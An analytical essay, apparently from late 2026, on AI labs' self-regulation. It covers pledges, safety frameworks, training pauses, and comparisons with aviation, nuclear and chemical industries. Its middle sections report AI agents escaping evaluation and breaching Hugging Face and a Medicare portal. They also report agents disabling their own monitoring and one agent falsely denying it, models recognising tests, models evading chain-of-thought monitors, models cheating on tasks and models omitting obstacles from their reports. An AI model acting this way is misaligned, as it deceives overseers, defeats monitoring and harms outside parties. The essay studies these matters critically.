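Fortune (2026) reported a similar suspicion in April, when OpenAI published policy ideas for an age of superintelligence, including public wealth funds and a shorter working week. OpenAI presented the ideas as a starting point for discussion, but critics called them a cover for "regulatory nihilism". A company gives up very little by making large proposals for the distant future, and they can draw attention away from smaller bills that would bind it now.

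Newton compared Altman's praise of democracy with what OpenAI did when legislatures tried to regulate AI. OpenAI lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act. It also lobbied against California's SB 1047, which would have set safety standards for frontier companies if the governor had not vetoed it. In Illinois, it backed a bill that would shield it from liability for serious harm if it published safety reports and had not caused the harm recklessly or on purpose. Newton acknowledged that lobbying is part of democracy, but described the Illinois bill as "a company writing rules to limit its own accountability".

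On 9 September, six days before Altman spoke to Benioff, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI was pushing for "mandatory national AI safety requirements" that would depend on what a model can do, and that it would keep supporting state laws until Congress acted. This is strong evidence against the idea that OpenAI wanted only voluntary rules that autumn. But a company can support regulation in general and still oppose each bill that would burden it, so the statement doesn't show how strict a law OpenAI would accept. The company's conduct on particular bills is a better test of that.

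The companies also have a fair point about badly designed laws. If a rule cost every developer $20 million a year to follow, OpenAI could easily afford it, but a start-up with $30 million in the bank would probably have to give up. The rule would then strengthen the companies that worry Sanders and Bannon. Requirements that apply only to the most capable models, as Lehane proposed, would avoid much of this harm. Legislators can also copy the voluntary standards that work.

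Some critics say the companies are using self-regulation in bad faith to delay government oversight. Sincerity would weaken this objection more than the others, because the accusation of bad faith would be false. But self-regulation could still cause the delay. The labs behind SAFA, the planned standards body, originally wanted federal oversight, but their voluntary effort gave politicians a reason to wait.

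### What the public thinks

If the public has a right to take part in these decisions, its opinion matters. In April, Platformer cited a survey in which a majority of voters thought that AI was advancing too quickly and that superintelligence would be mostly harmful. In the same survey, AI was gaining importance to voters faster than any other issue. In a 2025 Pew survey, a majority of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years.

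Some people fear much worse than lost jobs. Marcus quotes a post about a Politico poll from the days before 16 September, in which nearly two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. That figure combines people who think disaster is likely with people who see only a moderate chance of it.

The timing of the Politico poll may have raised the figure. The post credits Jacob Coxon's resignation, and Marcus agrees that Coxon's "tall tales" had an effect. They may well have, but a single poll taken after the resignation cannot show how much opinion moved, and many voters were already uneasy in April, five months earlier.

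Someone who finds ChatGPT useful can still want OpenAI to take longer over the next model, just as a driver can want a speed limit. The companies therefore wouldn't answer these worries by pointing out that many of the worried people use their products every day.

The polls on speed and survival are evidence that many voters dislike the current pace of AI, but they don't show that voters agree with Sanders, Clark or anyone else about who should set a slower one. A person who thinks AI is moving too fast may trust Congress even less than OpenAI, or may want the companies to slow down by themselves.

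## Does the companies' record support the confidence?

AI companies have made public promises about safety since 2023, and researchers have checked how well they kept them. This record also helps show whether the companies are able to police themselves, because Altman's promise to slow down or stop depends on somebody at his company noticing in time that safety has fallen behind.

### Promises to governments

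In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included having people attack their models to find weaknesses, guarding the models' weights against theft, and reporting publicly on what the models could and couldn't do. Nine more companies joined later.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately, agreed about three-quarters of the time, and resolved their disagreements with their co-authors. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30. The average was 16, and Apple, which had joined last, got 4.

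The scores may be too low, because the companies had promised public reporting in only one of the eight commitments and could have kept others without saying so publicly. Some may instead be too high. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes sexual exploitation of children harder to detect. Companies whose models make no images or audio mostly got full marks for labelling AI-made images and audio.

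All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared confidential safety information with the government, and 11 companies offered no evidence that they protected their model weights. OpenAI lost points for failing to report its model's limitations. Companies seem to have kept their promises most reliably when doing so suited their business, which fits Zuckerberg's argument about customers.

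At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised something much closer to what Altman told Benioff. Each would publish a safety framework, meaning a policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. If a company could not keep a model's risks below the limits it had set, it would not develop or release that model.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks that existed at the time. Six signatories, including France's Mistral, had not published one. The study was done at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, and used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it ignored and 100% on one it met perfectly. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI got 33%, and the median was 18%. A company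 that copied its peers' best passage on every criterion would have scored 54%.

These scores rate documents, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its policy. The criteria also describe practices that older industries took decades to develop. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking.

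In most of the frameworks, the companies say only that they may consider a pause, or will pause as appropriate. OpenAI's leaders can accept whatever risk remains after the safeguards. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside testers publish their findings without interference, though Anthropic has since promised this to its embedded evaluators.

Musk's xAI had the worst record of keeping its promises among the leading labs. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the safety report it had promised. Its draft framework had set specific limits on dangerous abilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the limits for hacking. The final framework, published a month after the model, no longer contained those limits.

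Google DeepMind's revised framework lets it justify releasing a model on the grounds that the model adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. This makes sense for a single release, since holding back a model protects nobody if an equally dangerous one is already available. But small increases can compound over several releases. If every lab's rules allowed it to release a model 10% riskier than the riskiest one available, five such releases in a row would raise the risk by 61% without any lab breaking its own rules.

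### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on their conduct as well as their documents. For the July edition, seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. xAI, Mistral and China's DeepSeek failed. On existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI that could threaten human survival, no company scored above a D+.

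Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for drastic action on AI and that several of the experts share its fears. Mistral objected that the index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safeguards. All three companies that failed had also left the institute's survey unanswered, which may partly explain their grades. The experts used evidence from before 3 June, so they did not consider the Hugging Face break-in or the precautions that followed it.

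| Company | White House commitments kept, on public evidence | Score for safety framework | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| xAI | Not scored | 16% | F |

The percentages fall from the first column to the second mainly because the second test is much harder. The companies' ranking is more informative and changes little. OpenAI is always near the top, which gives some support to Altman's confidence in his own company. But he also vouched for the rest of the industry, including xAI, which ranks lower.

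The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause alone if their models came close to certain danger levels. This is the experts' most serious finding, and it does not depend on anybody's grading because anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones.

### How OpenAI changed its rules

A stopping condition specifies when a company will slow, pause or end its work on a model. OpenAI (2023) set out its first detailed ones in December 2023, in a policy called the Preparedness Framework. Under this policy, OpenAI would release a model only if the risk left after safeguards was medium or lower, and would stop developing it if that risk was critical.

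OpenAI revised the policy in April 2025, but the change was smaller than it sounds. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken steps to reduce the danger, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above medium. The old rule graded a model after safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* now grades what the model can do before safeguards, then requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A highly capable model with good safeguards could therefore have passed under either rule.

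The change that really loosened OpenAI's rules was an exception for competition. Fortune reported that OpenAI would even consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. At Dreamforce, Altman said that a company should keep its AI safe whatever its rivals do, so either OpenAI has to drop this exception or his statement was less absolute than it sounded.

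The policy still constrained OpenAI to some extent in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company decided on 7 August that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the critical level for hacking. At that level the framework requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release. OpenAI extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with software tools. It also moved work on the model into more secure environments, and much of that work had to wait until the move was complete.

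OpenAI released Astra to the public about four weeks after it reached that conclusion. Its safeguards may have been good enough by then, or "sufficiently minimize" may be an easy standard to meet. Outsiders cannot tell which, and OpenAI's leaders make the decision.

OpenAI also announced that it would rewrite the framework, which The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* describes as the document the company uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to ship. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company presented its new measures as part of a broader tightening of standards. The measures it had already introduced were stricter than before. Still, a company that can rewrite its rules just as a model reaches the highest level they define could as easily have relaxed them.

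In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI, over four years. Less than a year later both leaders of the team doing this work, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". People familiar with the team told Fortune that it had never received anything close to the promised share (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*).

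The pledge was also smaller than it looked. It covered a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI had in 2023, so if the total later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of it. OpenAI said in August 2026 that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. That 20% is substantial, but it is a share of a different total and doesn't fulfil the pledge.

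### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. The company said it would pause development and release if a model was about to reach a new level of danger before the matching safeguards were ready. It has since made both large and small changes to the policy. In May 2025 it amended a footnote so that the security standard for its next level no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it applied that standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

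The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic argues in the new version that if one developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. It therefore separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of those recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An executive had told TIME that such promises made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

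The old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capability level without equivalent ones. Some Anthropic employees had nevertheless described the policy as binding. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one critic recalls more than a dozen occasions when employees said the policy tied them to the mast, so that they could not give in to later temptation.

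Williams and Freund, who study AI governance at the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but later accepted it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular reports on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. But it still sets most of its own goals and judges its own progress.

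They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. A decision on 10 February shows how this could matter. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of a junior researcher. If the model had been able to, the company would have had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. In the policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) admits that ruling out this ability was becoming difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later the new policy removed that threshold and left only a higher one.

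The timing looks bad, though Anthropic had voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Later amendments restored a little of what Anthropic had given up. In April it said it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate, and it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from the board, the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports.

Anthropic's record is awkward for Altman's case. Anthropic, which has the best grades of the labs, made an almost unconditional promise to stop, then dropped it before any model had triggered it. Altman made a similar promise seven months later and has not explained why OpenAI would find it easier to keep.

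### What the labs stopped in the summer of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work that summer, which is the best evidence in Altman's favour. OpenAI reported its pause on 18 August. Anthropic's came after two incidents, one of them in a security test by Britain's AI Security Institute (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Meta's delay became public when Zuckerberg mentioned it in September.

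| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Still on hold on 18 August, with no end date |
| Anthropic | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks |
| Meta | The release of Muse | Several months |

OpenAI and Anthropic both thought that part of the trouble had begun in reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, so pausing that stage was a sensible response as well as a visible one.

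OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had also caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Immediately after the break-in, it stopped running its best models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, and it checked each kind of work before letting it resume. Anthropic began moving about 150 engineers from products to security in April, before the incidents. These steps show that the companies did not care only about speed.

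However, the two-week pause covered only models intended for release, and OpenAI continued smaller training runs. On 8 September, three weeks after announcing the pause, it disclosed the unreleased system that had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Outsiders could not tell from the announcement whether the pause had affected that system.

Outsiders also could not confirm that any of the work had stopped. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed how OpenAI's models had behaved in the break-in, but neither OpenAI's account nor Nolan's describes an outside check on the pauses. A supplier of computing power might notice idle machines, but a lab can keep its machines busy with other work while it pauses a training run.

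Meta's delay is the hardest to assess. According to Kanchwala's *'Trust & Alignment Are Quickly Becoming The Most Important Capabilities'*, Zuckerberg said outside evaluators already helped the company in several areas. He did not say which evaluators had examined Muse or what they had found. Companies also delay products that don't work well enough yet, and outsiders can't tell that kind of delay from one made for safety. If the danger is that a model escapes during testing, delaying its release also protects the public less than pausing its training.

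The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic came after their models had already broken into other people's systems. OpenAI could have stopped earlier, but it let the evaluation continue after seeing an escape in late May. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator popular in the industry, called the pauses a possible success but added, "Next time let's do it proactively". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but the public needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than improvised decisions.

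The companies also paused under fairly easy conditions. Each company had just suffered a public embarrassment, each was reportedly preparing to sell shares, and its closest rival was slowing down at about the same time. Altman's promise would be much harder to keep if a lab found a problem that nobody else knew about while its rivals were catching up.

### Can a company tell when safety has fallen behind?

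A company that is willing to stop can still stop too late if it doesn't notice the problem. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not catch the July break-in as it happened, and The Next Web reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI said it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. So its monitoring failed partly because the company misjudged where the danger was.

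In the new system, simple detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and its written reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Nolan describes the pause as automatic, but according to OpenAI, staff have to do it.

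An AI agent can do a lot in an hour. The one that attacked Hugging Face took tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, or several hundred an hour. Anthropic's new tool is faster in principle, because it automatically blocks an apparent escape and ends the task, then alerts a person.

Both systems also have to recognise misbehaviour. Today's models work through hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, which a monitor can read for signs of deceit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, discussed this method in his September essay, *An Alien Mind*. TMTPost reports that OpenAI has staked more on it than on any other alignment method, and that Pachocki admitted it was becoming less reliable because models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. If a model can control what its chain of thought reveals, harmless-looking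 steps are weak evidence that it is behaving well.

Pachocki had no obvious reason to exaggerate this weakness, since he is responsible for the research. According to The Next Web, he also argued that no lab should keep scaling up at maximum speed. Yet he wrote that OpenAI was focusing its research on recursive self-improvement because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. OpenAI was therefore trying to make its models improve faster while its chief scientist doubted one of its main ways of checking them.

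Testing has a similar problem. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored about the same as its predecessor on most of the company's alignment tests. OpenAI's system card, a report published with the model, says that Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*). In some tests Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

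Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of tasks when it thinks they are real, but in only 1% when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of its tests, it misbehaves in 5.5% of them. If the next version recognises 90%, the figure drops to 1.9%. Measured misbehaviour falls by almost two-thirds, although the model behaves no better in real use. A steady score, like GPT-6.2 Astra's, could likewise hide worse behaviour in real use.

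Tests can also overstate how often a model will misbehave, because a model that thinks nothing is real may behave worse than it otherwise would. Anthropic found that its Mythos 5 model kept believing it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was on the real internet, and that the model took harmful actions there. Test results therefore don't reliably set an upper or lower limit on how often a model will misbehave.

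Even honest test results may not settle whether a new model is better aligned than an earlier one. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated office work than GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Someone has to decide whether the improvement outweighs those omissions.

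Outsiders can measure some of this too. In early December the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios:

| Model | Company | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
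| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Less than five months after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's newest model cheated less than any other model that Gray Swan tested. If OpenAI's changes to training caused the improvement, they worked quickly. But the model often recognises tests and may have recognised some of Gray Swan's, so it could cheat more in real use.

A low rate can still mean many incidents. About 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem. If 0.8% of a group that size cheated, that would be 80 agents, and they could share what they had learned with the rest, as OpenAI's agents did on the German wiki.

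The results are bad for the industry as a whole. Google made the worst model, which cheated almost 80 times as often as the best. Google's other model in the table cheated in only 8% of runs, so a good result for one of a company's models doesn't guarantee a good result for another. These scenarios don't show how often customers will see such behaviour, but every company's models faced the same ones, and at least two models on the market cheated in more than half of their runs.

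### Published incidents

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later it described two newer cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI said the agents might simply have been too persistent, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

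Altman's supporters can say that publishing these 19 cases is the openness he asked for at Dreamforce. Few companies volunteer that they have lost control of a product and don't know why. Other labs can now look for the same fault in their own models, and a lab that publishes nothing may just be looking less carefully. His critics can answer that a company in control of its models would not have such cases to publish.

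The number of published incidents cannot show whether the confidence is justified. Suppose one lab has 25 incidents, notices 20 and publishes 19, while another has 500, notices 25 and publishes 19. Their public records look the same, although the second lab has 20 times as many incidents and misses almost all of them. If California is right that OpenAI had disclosed only about a third of its known incidents, the company's public list is far from complete.

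A better test is who found an incident and how soon the victim heard about it. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

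Altman's argument depends on OpenAI being both candid and in control of its models, and the breach counts against at least one of these. If OpenAI knew about the breach in June, it did not tell a government for about three months, which is hard to reconcile with a culture of open reporting. If it found out only later, its monitoring had missed an intrusion into a national health system.

OpenAI deserves credit for the cases it did publish, particularly the one in which its agents interfered with its monitoring, because that case undermines its own claim to be in control. Publishing an incident is evidence of honesty about a failure, but the failure still happened. The two readings are compatible, and both seem partly right for 2026.

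Most of the 19 cases predate the safeguards that OpenAI introduced after July, so they don't show whether those safeguards work. The October cases are a bad sign, because the agents had weakened the monitoring that was supposed to catch them. A run of incidents that OpenAI caught within its new one-hour limit and reported to the victims before they asked would be stronger evidence than a fall in published incidents. A fall alone would not be enough, because it could also mean that the models had become better at hiding what they did.

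## Has self-regulation worked in other dangerous industries?

AI companies are fairly new to policing themselves, but some other industries have done it for decades. At Dreamforce, Altman cited aviation as a model, and both he and Benioff treated social media as a warning. Herrera reports that Benioff compared the current trouble with AI to social media's early mistakes. According to 赵, Altman said that social platforms had done some good, but that he doesn't let his children watch short videos. Neither man seems to have discussed nuclear power or chemicals, which are closer tests of self-regulation because companies in both industries set up formal schemes to police each other.

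### How aviation learns from near misses

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington to land, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the industry had no way to warn pilots at other airlines. Flying's *ASRS* traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began in 1975, to this crash.

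A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic who makes or notices a mistake can report it to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone in aviation. NASA cuts off the strip with the reporter's name and sends it back as a receipt without keeping a copy. It then removes other details that could identify people, analyses the report and publishes what it learns. NASA (2021) considers its independence necessary for building trust. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, says in *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) that it never asks NASA for names and that NASA has never breached anyone's confidentiality.

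The FAA also rewards people for reporting. When it learns of a violation from another source, it can still record it, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if the person broke the rule unintentionally, has a clean record for the past five years and reported it to NASA within ten days. Reports of crimes and accidents don't qualify, and NASA sends them to the authorities with the names attached.

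Altman asked for companies to be open about their accidents, whereas aviation keeps reports of small mistakes confidential and requires accidents to be reported. The NTSB investigates those accidents, and the FAA decides whether a new aircraft may carry passengers.

A similar system for AI might have helped in the summer of 2026. The escape that OpenAI saw in late May was a near miss, and a confidential report could have warned Anthropic and other labs in June. But the report might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI already knew about the escape and let the evaluation continue. The FAA's offer also works only because pilots have licences they could lose. The United States has no agency that licenses frontier labs or their researchers, so nobody can make them the same offer.

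Aviation's method of learning from accidents also suits accidents of limited size. Altman said AI companies would learn as much as they could from each accident, according to The News International. A plane crash kills at most a few hundred people, and what investigators learn from it makes millions of later flights safer. But Altman also fears a loss of control over AI, and people might not get the chance to learn from that.

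### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

The FAA doesn't have enough specialists to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do part of the work on its behalf. The manufacturer still pays them. By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87% of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

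That work included plans covering MCAS, new software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing let the software act on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Four of the FAA's representatives inside Boeing knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

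In 2013 another representative agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. Boeing staff feared that calling it new would lead to more certification work and pilot training. When Boeing surveyed its representatives in 2016, 39% of respondents said they felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, but the Department of Transportation's inspector general reached a similar conclusion. The inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The arrangement also did not ensure that Boeing's representatives were independent enough.

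The regulator also made mistakes. In March 2016, hours after Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, the FAA let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The Department of Transportation OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) later found those processes ineffective.

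The 737 MAX is therefore a warning to people who expect a regulator to solve the problem, because a regulator that relies on the company for all its information can approve a dangerous product. But the example counts even more against Altman and Zuckerberg's argument. Boeing had experienced engineers, demanding customers and strong commercial reasons to avoid a crash, and the two crashes cost it more than $20 billion. It was also racing Airbus to sell a more efficient aircraft, and managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room.

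Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators should be more willing to report bad news than Boeing's representatives, who were Boeing employees, unless the lab can choose friendlier evaluators next time.

### How the nuclear industry inspects itself

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, the operators made the problem worse, and part of a reactor's core melted. Nobody was hurt. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, the same kind of failure had happened eleven times before, but the plants had not shared information about it.

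That December, the companies that ran America's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) gives the fullest account of how INPO works and considers it as a model for the oil industry. When the report was published, INPO covered 66 sites run by 26 companies.

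INPO inspects every site every two years. About 20 people spend two weeks preparing and two weeks at the plant, where they examine maintenance and training and watch the operators deal with simulated emergencies. A third of the team are permanent inspectors, and another third are on loan from the industry for up to two years. The rest come from other companies' plants for that one inspection. INPO pays industry salaries, which government agencies often can't match, so its inspectors know as much as the people they inspect.

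INPO grades each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president takes the 26 chief executives into a private room and tells them all the grades. Any executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain why on the spot. A 5 leads to a shutdown, but no plant had received one since the late 1980s. At the dinner with other guests, INPO names only the plants that got a 1.

Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes the nuclear power industry's self-regulation as a surprising success. The title refers to the risk that one more serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. Each executive therefore had a selfish reason to care how well the others ran their reactors.

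Besides embarrassment, the operators faced pressure from their insurer, a company they own together. It sees INPO's grades and charges well-run plants less. No company had ever left INPO. One that did would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably lose its cover.

INPO also had the backing of a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant. From 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some staff slept on the job, and found the owner's response unsatisfactory. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. A panel convened by INPO condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs. The two organisations still work together, and in May 2026 they published a joint report on nuclear safety, *The United States of America Tenth National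 Report*.

A year after Three Mile Island, American reactors ran about 60% of the time. By 2010 the figure had been above 90% for three years, according to Claims Journal (2010). Emergency shutdowns also became much rarer. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) was not solely responsible for these improvements, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after the accident. And a reactor that runs reliably is not necessarily safe from a rare disaster.

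A comparison with the World Association of Nuclear Operators suggests that INPO's powers mattered. Operators around the world founded this similar body after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, but it has no real authority and offers no effective financial incentive. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences concludes that it mainly shares information. The academy also finds that the industry still overlooked some warnings, such as a 1999 storm that flooded the Le Blayais plant in France. In 2011, a much larger flood knocked out the backup power at Fukushima in Japan.

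The other comparison is with coal power. American electricity companies resisted federal rules on toxic coal ash and offered a voluntary plan instead. *Changing Business as Usual* recounts that the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back, and that in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The dam's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, also ran nuclear plants that INPO inspected, so it faced strict inspection by its peers for one hazard and a voluntary plan for another. The voluntary plan also reduced the pressure on the regulator to act, and critics of the AI companies fear that the companies' own plan will do the same.

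INPO is the best precedent for Altman's view that an industry can police itself, but part of its success may not transfer to AI. In 1979 most American electricity companies had a monopoly in their own area, so an engineer from one could usually inspect another's reactor without helping a competitor. If an OpenAI engineer inspected Anthropic, each company would worry about its secrets, and antitrust lawyers might have concerns too. INPO also doesn't publish its grades, so copying it would do little to satisfy people like Sanders, who object that the companies make these decisions among themselves.

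### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched a programme called Responsible Care the next year, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1989. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. Nash found that trade associations impose such codes only in industries the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

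A company with a bad record has the most to gain from joining a self-regulation programme, because it can share the programme's good name while the other members do the expensive work. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, calls these problems adverse selection and free riding. An Australian study, Cunningham's *Policing Pollution* (1994), also identified collective action problems in Responsible Care.

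King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested whether Responsible Care worked. It used the figures on toxic releases that American factories have to report to the government. The sample contained about 1,500 chemical companies, both members and non-members, and the analysis adjusted for the size of each plant and what it made. If the programme worked, members should have cut their pollution faster than similar companies outside it.

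Members of the programme improved, but significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole, Lenox told a student newspaper (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit penalties. Their comparison can't fully rule out that the companies that joined had harder problems to fix, which would make the programme look worse than it was.

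Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran tried to deal with that problem in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), and reached a more favourable result. They studied accidents at 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Some companies had joined Responsible Care largely because regulators were pressing them about pollution, and the researchers used this to separate the programme's effect from existing differences between companies that joined and those that didn't. They estimated that the programme prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants.

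Both findings could be right. An explosion wrecks the company's own factory, so a company has reason to follow advice on preventing one even if nobody enforces it. Pollution mostly harms the neighbours, and a company saves money by ignoring a code on it. AI companies might likewise follow voluntary rules that protect their own systems and customers, but neglect those that mainly protect outsiders such as Hugging Face.

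*Changing Business as Usual* notes that the American association could expel a member that broke the rules, but Lenox said that the programme had no mechanism for enforcing them. Members have little reason to follow rules if they don't expect to be expelled for breaking them. In the 2000s the association began to require members to be certified by outside auditors, which suggests that it, too, had found promises insufficient.

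### What happened with social media

In 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube promised the European Commission that they would review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours. Outside groups tested them for the Commission by reporting posts. The companies removed 28% of the reported posts in the first test and 71% in 2020, but only 64% in 2022. The promise changed what the platforms did, at least while outside groups were testing them, but some of the improvement didn't last.

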